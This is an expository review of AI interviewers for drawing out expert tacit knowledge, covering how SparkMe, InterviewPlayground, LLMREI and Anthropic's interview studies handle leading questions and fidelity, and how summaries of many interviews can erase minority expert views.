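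None of these experiments tested that situation directly, because their questions were about events and facts, not the reasons for a judgement. The closest evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment, in which students agreed too readily that the pairs had influenced them, but those students were not experts. A direct test would be to suggest a false reason to some experts after they made a decision, then check whether they later gave it as their own.

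### Rewriting leading questions

An interviewer can avoid much of this risk by asking about a case without supplying its contents. Here are three leading questions and ways to rewrite them:

- "Which change in the baby's colour worried you?" assumes that a colour change worried the nurse. A neutral version is "What, if anything, worried you at that point?"
- "Firmness matters more to you than seed colour, doesn't it?" invites the grower to agree, and limits her to two factors. She could instead hear "How did you decide when to start picking last year?"
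- "Did you suggest drawing the cookies because the pupil couldn't picture the subtraction?" hands a maths teacher a ready-made reason. It is better to ask "What were you thinking when you suggested drawing the cookies?"

Guidelines for interviewing children follow the same principle. According to *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, the guidelines recommend requests such as "Tell me what happened" because they prompt children to recall events freely, whereas closed questions can be suggestive and may lead to false memories.

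The drawback of neutral questions is that experts leave out a great deal when nobody prompts them, as the surgeons did. An interviewer can prompt with less risk of leading the expert by taking the expert's own account first, and only then asking about particular things in a way that makes "no" an easy answer: "Did you notice anything about her skin, or not?" The transcript should show that the interviewer raised the subject, so that nobody later counts it as something the nurse volunteered.

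Warnings may also help. Loftus and colleagues report that people resist false information better if they are warned beforehand, though the protection may fade with time. An interviewer could begin by saying that some questions may be based on mistakes and asking the expert to point them out. Warnings given after the false information have had mixed results, but they work better when they specify the false detail. After asking a leading question, the interviewer should say which detail was wrong or unsupported before asking again.

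The interviewer's replies need the same care. If a teacher explains a decision and hears "That was very perceptive", he may give more explanations of the same kind, whether or not they are true. "Thank you. What did the pupil do next?" keeps him talking without judging his answer. Staying neutral may be difficult for language models because they tend to flatter people, a tendency that also affects the summaries they write.

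## SparkMe and InterviewPlayground: how AI interviewers question people

After every answer, an interviewer has to choose between asking more about it and moving on. Many AI interviewers, including InterviewGPT and Anthropic Interviewer, leave this choice to a language model that has a list of topics and some written advice on good interviewing. Other designs give the model less freedom. LLMRoleplay goes through its list in order and makes up to three attempts at each item. On the platform that Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) describe in *AInterviewer*, researchers write the main questions, which the software can ask word for word, and the model mainly writes the follow-ups.

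SparkMe, from Stanford University, instead estimates how much each line of questioning would add to the interview. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang first described it in February 2026 and added more tests in October.

### How SparkMe chooses a question

SparkMe has three agents, each a language model with its own task. The InterviewerAgent talks to the person. After each answer, the AgendaManager takes notes and marks off any topic covered in enough detail. After every second turn, the ExplorationPlanner simulates three ways the conversation could continue over the next three turns, generating both the questions and the person's answers. It then recommends the most promising one to the InterviewerAgent.

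To compare these continuations, the planner estimates how much each would add to the interview's overall value, or utility:

*U* = *αC* − *βL* + *γE*

- *U* is the utility of the interview.
- *C* is coverage of the planned subtopics. Each subtopic gets a score between 0 (not covered) and 1 (covered in enough depth), and *C* is the sum of these scores.
- *L* is the cost to the person being interviewed, such as the number of questions.
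- *E* is coverage of emergent subtopics, which are relevant themes that the person raises and the plan did not include. The scoring is the same as for *C*.
- *α*, *β* and *γ* are positive numbers that set how much each part counts. The researcher chooses them.

Suppose SparkMe is interviewing the pear grower with a guide of 48 subtopics. She has just mentioned that she keeps an eye on the forecast, which is not in the guide. The next planned subtopic is how she stores the fruit. When Anugraha and colleagues score interviews, they set *α* to 1/48, *β* to 1/72 and *γ* to 1/24, so a new theme is worth twice as much as a planned one. They charge nothing for the first ten questions and one unit for each question after that. If the grower has already answered ten, and one more question would fully cover either subject, the gains are:

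- Moving on to storage: 1/48 − 1/72 = 1/144, or about 0.007.
- Following up on the forecast: 1/24 − 1/72 = 4/144, or about 0.028.

The follow-up gains four times as much as moving on, and would still match it if her answer covered only half of the new theme. During an interview, however, the planner uses separate weights, which all default to 1. The two options would then tie, so a researcher who wanted more follow-ups would have to raise the weight on *E*.

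Rewarding new themes makes sense for tacit knowledge. The grower's passing remark is the conversation's best clue to how she really decides when to pick, and an interviewer who kept to the list would miss it.

### Nothing in the formula discourages leading

The formula has no term for leading questions. SparkMe could ask the grower, "What part does the forecast play, if any?" or "So it's really the forecast that tells you when to start?" If she agrees with the second question and adds some detail, it covers the theme in one question, just as the first would. The leading question might even score higher, because it gives her a complete idea to expand on.

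Anugraha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is incomplete and say researchers could add terms for clarity, rapport or ethical constraints. A penalty for each leading question would be easy to add, but the software would need a reliable way to recognise such questions.

An example in the paper shows how the planner's ideas can get into an interview. In a simulated test, a language model played someone who does legal research. This simulated person had described how an AI's errors could prompt new ideas. The planner imagined them using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". The interviewer then suggested thinking of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning", and the simulated person replied, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". The phrase seems to have come from the planner, but anyone reading only the answer would credit it to the person.

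*E* is meant to count only themes that the person introduced, but the software's four criteria for recognising a new theme concern its relevance and novelty, not who raised it. An idea that the interviewer suggested and the person accepted could therefore count as a discovery.

### What 70 workers and five researchers thought

In simulated interviews, SparkMe covered 97.7% of the planned subtopics on average, compared with 93.0% for the best of four rival systems. This advantage depended on the underlying model. When all the systems used GPT-4.1 mini, three rivals covered slightly more than SparkMe, although SparkMe still had the highest overall utility.

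Anugraha and colleagues then recruited 70 workers through the freelancing site Upwork, ten from each of seven occupational groups, including teachers, software engineers and human resources staff. Half talked to SparkMe and half to MimiTalk, a system in which one model supervises another. The interviews covered how the workers used AI and lasted up to 45 minutes. Afterwards, the workers looked at summaries of what they had discussed and rated the interview from 1 to 5.

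Five people with PhDs and experience in qualitative research or related fields also rated 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had asked the questions.

| Rated by | Quality | SparkMe | MimiTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Coverage | 4.37 | 3.14 |
| Workers | Depth | 4.06 | 3.09 |
| Workers | Correctness | 4.23 | 3.46 |
| Workers | Adapting to answers | 4.09 | 3.49 |
| Researchers | Building on answers | 4.00 | 2.95 |
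| Researchers | Drawing out useful detail | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Researchers | Not imposing assumptions | 3.75 | 4.20 |

The differences were statistically significant except for the last one, which favoured MimiTalk on the rating most relevant to leading questions. With only ten transcripts from each system, the true difference on that rating could be anywhere from a full point in MimiTalk's favour to a tenth of a point in SparkMe's. In line with SparkMe's lower score, the researchers found MimiTalk's questions generally shorter and more neutral, and said that SparkMe sometimes used "highly framed questions" or asked several things at once. An interviewer that builds closely on each answer has more chances to put its own interpretation into the next question, so the two results may be connected.

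The correctness rating is the closest the study comes to measuring fidelity. Workers who read the summaries mostly thought they were accurate. Having workers rate the summaries is a form of member checking, so its reliability depends on whether they notice when a summary differs from what they meant.

Other workers from the same profession rated the new themes from SparkMe's interviews 4.14 for relevance but only 2.62 for surprise. The search for new themes found none in MimiTalk's interviews, so these received the minimum score of 1 on every such rating.

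The study did not try to draw out how these workers do their jobs. One of the 48 subtopics was how much their tasks rely on "specialized, tacit domain knowledge", but that only requires a worker to estimate how much tacit knowledge she has, which is much easier than expressing any of it. Anugraha and colleagues also did not compare SparkMe with expert human interviewers, and they advise doing so before putting it to serious use.

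### How often SparkMe asked leading questions

In an appendix, Anugraha and colleagues report using an LLM judge to check the 70 interviews for leading questions. The judge scored each question from 1 (strongly leading) to 5 (using only the person's own ideas or universal terms). The researchers found the top three levels too similar to separate, so they merged them into a single score of 3, with 2 meaning mildly leading. On this three-point scale, SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. The judge rated two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's as strongly leading.

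These counts understate how common leading questions were because they exclude mildly leading ones. Each mildly leading question lowers the average by one point divided by the number of questions, so the averages imply that about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's were at least mildly leading. That would be one or two questions in an interview of 40.

The standard for the lowest score was also high. A question had to suggest a specific answer, and the reply had to raise reasonable doubt about whether it reflected the person's own experience. But a person who has adopted a suggestion may describe it fluently and sincerely, as some of the robbery witnesses seem to have done, and a judge who sees only the transcript cannot detect this.

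The five questions that got the lowest score are fairly mild. One of MimiTalk's was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?", which is leading only if the worker had not already said that none were suitable. One of SparkMe's began by saying it was "great to hear" that the worker had had positive experiences with AI, then asked whether AI had made the worker's skills more valuable or less necessary. The praise may matter more than the question, since the worker can infer from it which kind of answer the interviewer likes. Anugraha and colleagues do not describe comparing this judge's scores with human ratings of the same questions, so the 4% figure is only a rough guide.

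### Five interviewers and 450 people

*InterviewPlayground*, published in October 2026, describes a larger comparison. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the company Listen Labs tested SparkMe, MimiTalk, InterviewGPT, LLMRoleplay and StorySage, a system designed for writing autobiographies. All five used the language model GPT-5.4 mini. Each system interviewed 30 people on each of three topics: managing obesity, Asian American identity and politics, and using generative AI in office work. That made 15 studies with 450 people in total. Interviews lasted up to 30 minutes.

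The researchers counted an interviewer's question as leading if it was worded to suggest an expected answer, contained an assumption or otherwise steered the person. An LLM judge read the transcripts ten turns at a time and marked each question as leading or not. To test the judge, the researchers had three people with experience in qualitative research mark the same 100 excerpts. Their agreement with one another was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their median rating was 0.70.

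The judge therefore seems about as good at this task as an experienced person. But the people often disagreed, which suggests that many questions are borderline. An excerpt of ten turns may also leave out earlier answers that established what a question assumes.

The paper plots the number of leading questions each system asked but does not discuss which system asked the most. It treats the count as a description rather than a score because some styles of interviewing use leading questions deliberately. Treating the count this way is reasonable for an interviewer who wants to challenge a politician, but less so for one trying to find out what a nurse noticed.

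LLMRoleplay, one of the simplest interviewers, works through its list in order. It covered more of the guide than any other system and obtained the most relevant material, from both real and simulated people. Anugraha and colleagues had ranked it well below SparkMe in simulation. The two studies used different models, topics and time limits, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. Still, planning ahead does not seem necessary for good coverage.

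### Asking the same question six times

The researchers read the worst-rated transcripts for each system to find out why some people disliked their interviews. The most common failure was repeating a question. One person told InterviewGPT that it had asked the same question six times.

InterviewGPT tended to do this when it treated an answer as insufficient. Its instructions, which Anugraha and colleagues reprint with small changes, tell it to ask follow-up questions when people give short answers. They also tell it to move on if someone does not know the answer, but it may treat a short "no" as an answer that needs more detail. In pilot tests for *InterviewPlayground*, some people got stuck because an interviewer had run out of questions and could not stop, so the researchers gave all five systems a way to end the conversation.

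Repetition is annoying in an interview about office software, but it could do more harm in an interview about tacit knowledge. An expert who truthfully says "I don't know how I could tell" and is then asked again may conclude that this was the wrong answer. The boy at the wheel of fortune gave a false description under similar pressure. SparkMe's formula offers some protection because it penalizes every extra question, but it gives no credit for an honest "I don't know", which leaves the subtopic uncovered.

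### What the 0.86 correlation validates

*InterviewPlayground* mainly tests whether simulated interviews can predict how an AI interviewer will behave with real people. Each simulated person has a short biography, 200 written memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share private matters. The researchers reran the 15 studies with these simulated people and calculated how closely the 15 simulated averages followed the 15 real ones on each of 12 measures. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two sets of averages rose and fell exactly together.

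This is good evidence that a developer can use the simulation to compare interviewers before trying them on people. The correlation for leading questions was 0.98, so a system that asks more of them than another in simulation will probably do so with people too.

A correlation can be high even when the numbers differ. If every system asked real people twice as many leading questions as it asked simulated ones, the correlation could still be perfect. The simulation was also worse at predicting people's feelings, with correlations of 0.67 for overall experience and 0.60 for comfort. Real people often didn't mention their discomfort until after the interview, whereas simulated people said they did not want to discuss something, and the interviewer moved on.

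Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because both cases used the same interviewer software. The researchers repeated the simulation with other models playing the interviewees. Even when a tiny model played them poorly, the correlation for leading questions was 0.93, although the correlation for the amount of relevant material fell to 0.09. How often an interviewer asks leading questions seems to depend mostly on the interviewer and hardly at all on who is answering, so developers can test for leading questions cheaply.

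The simulation also depended partly on the real studies, because the researchers based the simulated people's mix of traits on what the 450 real people had said about themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the simulated people and judged most of the measures in both the real and simulated interviews, so any consistent error in its judgement could have made the two sets look more alike.

The 12 measures cover how much relevant material people provided, how the interviewer behaved and how people felt. None measures whether an answer is true, so the correlation of 0.86 doesn't show whether simulated or real people described their knowledge accurately.

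### Comparison with human interviewers

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI interviewer with human interviewers. At the University of Copenhagen, 41 students chatted by text about times when they had needed help with their studies. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to an AI interviewer and 21 to one of two human interviewers, who had some training but were not experts. The AI and the humans followed the same guide and instructions, which included avoiding leading questions. The AI used the AInterviewer design, with fixed main questions, and ran on a small open model.

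| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI interviewer collected 65% more text than the human interviewers in about the same time, mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question, while a person took 39. Only the differences in the number of questions and the total text were statistically significant. The study was too small to show that the answers were equally specific, and those given to human interviewers could have scored up to about 0.7 points higher.

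The number of questions partly reflects the interview guide, which allowed at most 44. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit. Guven and colleagues also warn that length is a doubtful measure of depth, since a short phrase can carry a lot of meaning and a long answer may just be wordy. Darlene's account began with "She just looked funny", which would score poorly on both length (21 characters) and specificity.

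Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, all in interviews with the AI. Guven and colleagues could not tell whether these students found it easier to refuse a machine, treated the interview more like a survey, or were tired of repeated follow-ups. The skipping is not clearly a fault, because it may be better than inventing an answer.

The AI interviewer was also less reliable than the table suggests. On the first day it repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long, irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and fixed the system before continuing. Typing slowed the human interviewers down and deprived them of tone of voice and facial expression, which help build trust.

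Guven and colleagues did not measure whether either kind of interviewer obeyed the instruction to avoid leading questions. A sample conversation in the paper, on a different subject, suggests this would be worth checking. Someone guesses that they were "about 20" when they first thought about the green transition. The interviewer then asks what "specific event or experience at the age of 20" led them to it. This wording treats a guess as a fact and assumes there was a specific event, but the person may have become interested gradually.

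### An interviewer that supplies the answers

Before writing software for a client, developers interview the client to find out what the software needs to do. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 such interviews with students who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. Some interviews used a three-sentence prompt that told the model to "Bombard the stakeholder with questions", and the others used a long prompt based on published guidelines.

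The students then rated interviews for common mistakes, such as asking very long questions or leaving out a final summary. They scored each mistake from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it had occurred, so the scores are opinions rather than counts of errors. In 64% of cases with the long prompt and 59% with the short one, the students disagreed that the mistake had occurred. Korn and colleagues conclude that the chatbot made about as many mistakes as trained students had in 18 earlier interviews.

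They also knew what each "client" needed, because it was in the description the student had read. The short prompt did better on this test, drawing out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly.

However, the short prompt made the chatbot more likely to suggest its own ideas. Korn and colleagues sorted every question by how it related to the conversation. With the short prompt, 15.3% of questions introduced ideas the client had not mentioned, compared with 10.4% for the long prompt. In one such question, the chatbot asked whether the salon owner would like "appointment reminders, loyalty programs, or feedback collection". The researchers observe that these suggestions sometimes changed the direction of the interview.

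Suggestions can help in software design, because a client may not know what is possible, but they make the 61% harder to interpret. The researchers read the summary of each interview to judge which requirements the interviewer had elicited, so a requirement would count the same whether the client volunteered it or accepted it from a list.

In one interview, the chatbot asked how a customer would make a booking. The student replied, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?", and the chatbot described the whole process, screen by screen. If the aim had been to record what the student knew, the record should have said that they were not sure. A summary that included the chatbot's description would have replaced the student's uncertainty with a more complete but less accurate answer.

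### Testing whether the answers are true

These studies measure how much people say, how many planned topics they cover and how the interviewer behaves. These measures matter because an expert cannot pass on much if the interviewer skips half the subject or annoys her so much that she stops talking. But an interviewer could do well on all of them and still collect an account of how she works that is detailed and relevant but false.

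Two of the studies did check answers against a list of facts. Korn and colleagues used their lists of requirements, and the simulated tests of SparkMe used a written profile of each interviewee. But these interviewees had received their knowledge in words, like the simulated employees in Zuin and colleagues' study, so they had no tacit knowledge to draw out.

*InterviewPlayground* has most of what a more demanding test would need. Its software stores every memory a simulated person has. Its instructions tell simulated people with poor memories to accept details assumed in the interviewer's questions, and tell those with good memories to correct the interviewer's mistakes. Researchers could therefore count the false details each interviewer plants by comparing what the simulated people say with their stored memories, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

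Researchers could interview real experts about cases that have records. They could compare a nurse's account of a shift with the baby's chart, and a grower's account of last autumn with her harvest diary and the weather reports. The records would reveal some of the errors, but they would not show what the nurse noticed or why the grower decided as she did. If researchers randomly assigned experts to neutral or leading versions of the same interview, they could also see how many of those errors came from the questions.

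## Anthropic Interviewer: from many interviews to one account

Anthropic has records of how people use its Claude models and has had Claude interview people about how they use AI, so it can compare what people say with what they do. Its two interview studies also raise a new problem, which is how to turn a very large number of transcripts into one account.

For the first study, Anthropic (December 2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking sites. Of these, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 did creative work. The second study, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, March 2026), covers 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages.

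Neither study tried to draw out how experts do their jobs. A microbiologist in the first study mentioned a bacterial strain that needs attention when its cells reach certain colours, and said the differences "have to be seen to be understood". The interview recorded that this tacit knowledge exists, but not how to tell the colours apart.

### Which steps people reviewed

The first study had three stages. For planning, the researchers wrote instructions that included their research goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. The software, Anthropic Interviewer, then drafted the questions and their order, and the researchers edited the draft. For the interviews, Claude held a text conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person and chose the follow-up questions itself. For the analysis, a researcher worked with Anthropic Interviewer, which used the interview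 plan and the transcripts to answer the research questions and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool grouped the transcripts into themes and counted how many people raised each one.

Giving the software the hypotheses was risky because an interviewer who knows what the researchers expect may pursue answers that fit and pass over those that don't. Human interviewers can be biased in this way too, but twenty of them would probably be biased in somewhat different directions, whereas one set of instructions can bias all 1,250 interviews in the same direction. The analysis also started from the interview plan, so the same expectations could influence both the questions and how the answers were interpreted.

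In the second study, Claude asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted the follow-ups. Other Claude-based software then sorted the conversations, giving each person one main wish for AI and as many concerns as they had expressed. Claude also selected representative quotations. A small team at Anthropic analysed the responses after names and other personal details had been removed, and people checked the quotations again for such details before publication. These steps protect privacy, but they don't check whether Claude put each person in the right category.

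Reading all 80,508 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But checking a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong categories to within about five percentage points.

After their interviews in the first study, 97% of participants rated the conversation at least 5 out of 7 for how well it had captured their thoughts. These ratings do not show whether participants would have accepted the analysis of what they said.

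### A gap between interviews and usage records

In the first study, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning it worked on tasks with them. The other 35% described it as automation, meaning it did tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a more even split of 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

Anthropic lists five possible explanations. The interviewees may differ from the users in the records. Interviewees may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make their use more collaborative than the records show. They may use other companies' models for different tasks. Their descriptions may not match their behaviour, or they may experience their use as more collaborative than it is. Under the first three explanations, all the interviewees could have answered accurately.

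The comparison also mixes units, since the interview figures are counts of people and the record figures are counts of tasks. Suppose a teacher spends an afternoon planning a course with Claude and then has it format nine worksheets. She can truthfully say that she mainly uses it as a collaborator, although nine of her ten tasks were automation. The gap is therefore a reason to doubt what people said about their AI use, but it doesn't measure how wrong they were. A better test would compare each person's interview with their own records. Anthropic plans a similar test with scientists who receive its grants, to see whether their conversations with Claude fit the hopes they express in interviews.

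Within the interviews themselves, what people said they wanted sometimes differed from what they said they did. All 125 creative professionals mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, but many later described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split as 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. A report that included only the wish for control would have quoted these people correctly but left out what they said happened in practice.

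### Productivity or time with family?

The second study asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, wanted to leave routine tasks to AI and concentrate on more valuable work, which Anthropic calls professional excellence. Another 11% mainly wanted time for family, friends, hobbies or rest.

Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity but gave other priorities when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. It writes that a wish to automate e-mails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with ...". By writing "in actuality", Anthropic claims that the second answer was the real wish, but the interviews show only that people gave it after a second question.

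One participant published their whole conversation with Claude as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, so we can see how such questions were worded. The participant wanted help with research and planning, because small tasks kept getting in the way of the important part of their side projects. Claude asked, "what does that free you up to actually do?" The question rests on the assumption that AI is valuable for what it frees people to do, though the participant had just implied this. They replied that they wanted to be like the conductor of an orchestra, and when Claude asked why that mattered, they talked about taking care over quality. The questions therefore didn't lead everyone to talk about family, but we can't tell from one transcript how often they did.

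Claude also restated most answers before asking its next question. This can be useful, and Barari (2026) lists the chance to check an interpretation on the spot as an advantage of conversational interviews. But Claude added praise such as "beautifully articulated" to its restatements, which makes them awkward to reject. When the participant described having been "lost in a pretty bad mental space for a few days", Claude restated this as losing "your sense of self", a more serious claim. Claude asked a new question in the same message, and the participant answered it without commenting on the wording.

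Repeated "why" questions can uncover a motive that a person did not think to mention, but they can also create one. Suppose the pear grower wants AI to keep her spraying records. If the interviewer asks what this would free her to do, she may say she could eat supper with her children. If the interviewer asks what it would improve in the orchard, she may say she could inspect the far rows more often. Both answers may be sincere, but which one goes into the report depends on which question the interviewer asked.

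If an interviewer keeps asking why a wish matters, almost any wish leads to family, health, security or happiness. Anthropic concludes that most people's visions come down to wanting AI to help them live better, not just work faster. This is probably true, but it isn't specific to AI, since most people want a car or a pay rise for the same reason.

An experiment could test whether follow-up questions uncover people's motives or produce them. Researchers would randomly assign people who mention productivity to one of three follow-ups: "What would that free you up to do?", "What would that let you do better at work?" or "Could you tell me more?" If family came up about equally often in all three groups, people probably had the motive already. If it came up mainly after the first question, the wording had at least affected which of several motives people mentioned. Anthropic could also count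 how many people mentioned family before Claude asked about any deeper hope.

What people do with the time they save is further evidence. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother "last Tuesday" instead of finishing tasks, and a memory of a particular day is more convincing than a general hope. A freelance software engineer in France said their ratio of work to rest had not changed at all. Diaries kept over several months would show which experience is more common, although someone who badly wants more time at home may have an employer who fills every hour they save.

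Asking the same people again a month later would be a weaker test. Someone who came up with a motive during the interview might remember and repeat it in good faith, much as the robbery witnesses repeated the chatbot's false details.

A report can avoid the problem by giving both answers in order: the person wanted to automate e-mails and, when asked what this would make possible, mentioned time with family. In the study, however, the software had to choose one main wish for each person, so the 19% and 11% depend partly on how it classified people who had expressed both.

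### Objections from qualitative researchers

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) wrote *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* in response to Anthropic's claim to have run the largest qualitative study ever. They accept that an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data, meaning non-numerical material such as text, but deny that this amounts to qualitative inquiry, which explores the meaning people give to their experiences.

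Cotter and colleagues first argue that a human interviewer takes in a person's words, tone and manner and responds to the moment, whereas Anthropic Interviewer carries out fixed instructions. This is somewhat overstated, because Claude wrote new follow-ups for each answer and, in the published transcript, returned to a remark the participant had made several answers earlier. But they also point out that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-ups in the second study. This gap is serious because readers need the instructions to judge whether the questions steered participants toward their answers about family.

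Their next objection concerns positionality, which is how a researcher's background and relationship to participants affect what participants say and how the researcher understands it. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk about debt more comfortably with an interviewer who did too. An AI model has no life history to share, but Cotter and colleagues add that this does not make it neutral, since it can reflect the views in its training data and those of its developers. This interviewer also had an obvious position, as an AI company's product asking that company's customers about AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these customers already found AI useful and that the interview asked about their hopes before their concerns.

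Finally, they argue that a model cannot be reflexive, meaning it cannot examine how its own assumptions affect the research. The people running a study can do some of this for it. In Anthropic's first report, the researchers list their own interests among the limitations and make the transcripts public so others can look for a different interpretation. But after an interview, researchers cannot change a question that steered someone, whereas an attentive interviewer might change it during the conversation.

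One reader of the article agreed that AI cannot fully replace human interviewers, but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many languages. The realistic alternative to 80,508 AI interviews was a questionnaire, which would have had no follow-up questions. This argument is weaker for studies of expertise, because they rarely need so many people. For example, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter obtained 70 cues from 17 nurses.

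Another reply is that people may disclose more to a machine. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites research in which people answered more candidly through anonymous digital interfaces than to human interviewers, particularly on sensitive subjects. Anthropic did not expect so many open and thoughtful responses, which included accounts of bereavement and war. The participant who published the transcript volunteered the story about their mental health even though Claude had begun by asking people not to share health details. An expert might admit a mistake to an AI interviewer that she would hide from a colleague, but this candor would not help her express knowledge she has no words for.

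### Three experts and an average that none of them holds

Combining interviews can lose knowledge even if every transcript is accurate. Suppose a fruit company asks three refrigeration engineers how likely the cooling unit in its pear store is to fail this winter. They answer 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 25%, an estimate that none of them gave.

The engineers' reasons explain the difference. The first two know that a technician serviced the unit in spring and that this model rarely fails. The third knows this too, but she has seen a new coolant damage the seals on two similar units, and this store switched to that coolant in August. The first two have not heard of the problem.

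The real disagreement is about the seals. If the coolant is damaging them, the risk is about 60%, and if it isn't, the risk is about 7.5%, midway between the first two estimates. Writing *q* for the probability that the coolant is damaging the seals, the overall risk is:

0.60*q* + 0.075(1 − *q*)

This equals 25% when *q* is one third. No engineer estimated *q* at one third; it has that value because one of the three people in the room had seen the damage. If the company asked seven more engineers who had not seen it, and they all said 7.5%, the average would fall to about 13% even though nobody had learned anything new about the seals.

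Taking the median, or middle value, gives a different answer of 10%, which would be the same if the third engineer had said 99%. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods used in clinical trials, notes that the median represents a "typical" expert and is not influenced by extreme opinions. This keeps one expert's mistake from distorting the result, but it can also hide a valid warning.

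A short summary can keep the disagreement and the reasons for it:

> Two engineers put the risk of failure this winter at 5% and 10%, because the unit was serviced in spring and this model rarely fails. A third puts it at 60% because she has seen the new coolant damage the seals on two similar units. The other two had not heard about this damage. Inspecting the seals would resolve most of the disagreement.

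This is only slightly longer than a sentence giving the average, and the company can tell from it what to do next. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, notes that large differences between experts' judgements may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests that it may be best to keep such judgements separate, so that decision makers can see how each one affects the result.

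Sometimes a single number is necessary, as when an insurer sets the premium for a cooling unit. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* explains that analysts often need one combined estimate to feed into a larger model, and that groups tend to do better in these exercises than the average individual. So 25% may be a reasonable forecast, but it poorly describes what the engineers think. A report can give the forecast alongside their separate views.

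It is better still if the engineers hear one another's reasons first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, in which experts first make private estimates and write down their reasons. They then discuss their largest differences, and each makes a second estimate. The first two engineers might raise their estimates considerably after hearing about the seals. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes a similar choice. When two experts answer yes and one answers no, the team can record a majority for yes or ask the dissenter to explain.

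### What language models do with disagreement

Language models tend to understate disagreement when they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on thousands of written opinions about public issues. In one part, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs and said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. The summaries represented those who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an open-ended question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02.

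These gaps are fairly small, and the scores came from a model that was trained on human ratings and matched them only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48). But the gaps do not seem to be accidental, since randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Summaries tended to underrepresent these too, although most came from different people.

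The researchers think self-described minorities lost out partly because they wrote with less confidence, using phrases such as "I'm not sure". This is worrying for anyone summarising interviews with experts, because experts often express tacit knowledge hesitantly, as when Darlene said the baby "just looked funny". The most valuable remark may also be one that nobody else made.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried combining opinions before writing a summary. They used film reviews because critics openly contradicted one another about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. A language model first recorded what each critic thought of seven aspects, such as the plot and the acting. A mathematical procedure then found the set of verdicts that differed least overall from the reviews, and a language model put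 these verdicts into words. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without this procedure, but others did much worse. Separating the combining of opinions from the writing made the results more consistent across models.

The separation also lets a reader inspect how the software combined the views. But the software kept only whether each critic liked an aspect, not why. If it were applied to the three engineers, it might report that opinions on the cooling unit were mixed and leave out the seals.

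### The Habermas Machine

A different approach is to show people the combined account and let them object. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does this, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

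Participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five. They never spoke to one another. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and the process then ran as follows:

1. One language model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions.
2. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a few to show the group.
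3. The members ranked these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
4. Each member privately criticised the winning statement.
5. The system wrote new drafts using the criticisms, and the members ranked those too.
6. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and the comparison did not include a round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

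After the round of criticism, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Members ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

### How it treated minorities

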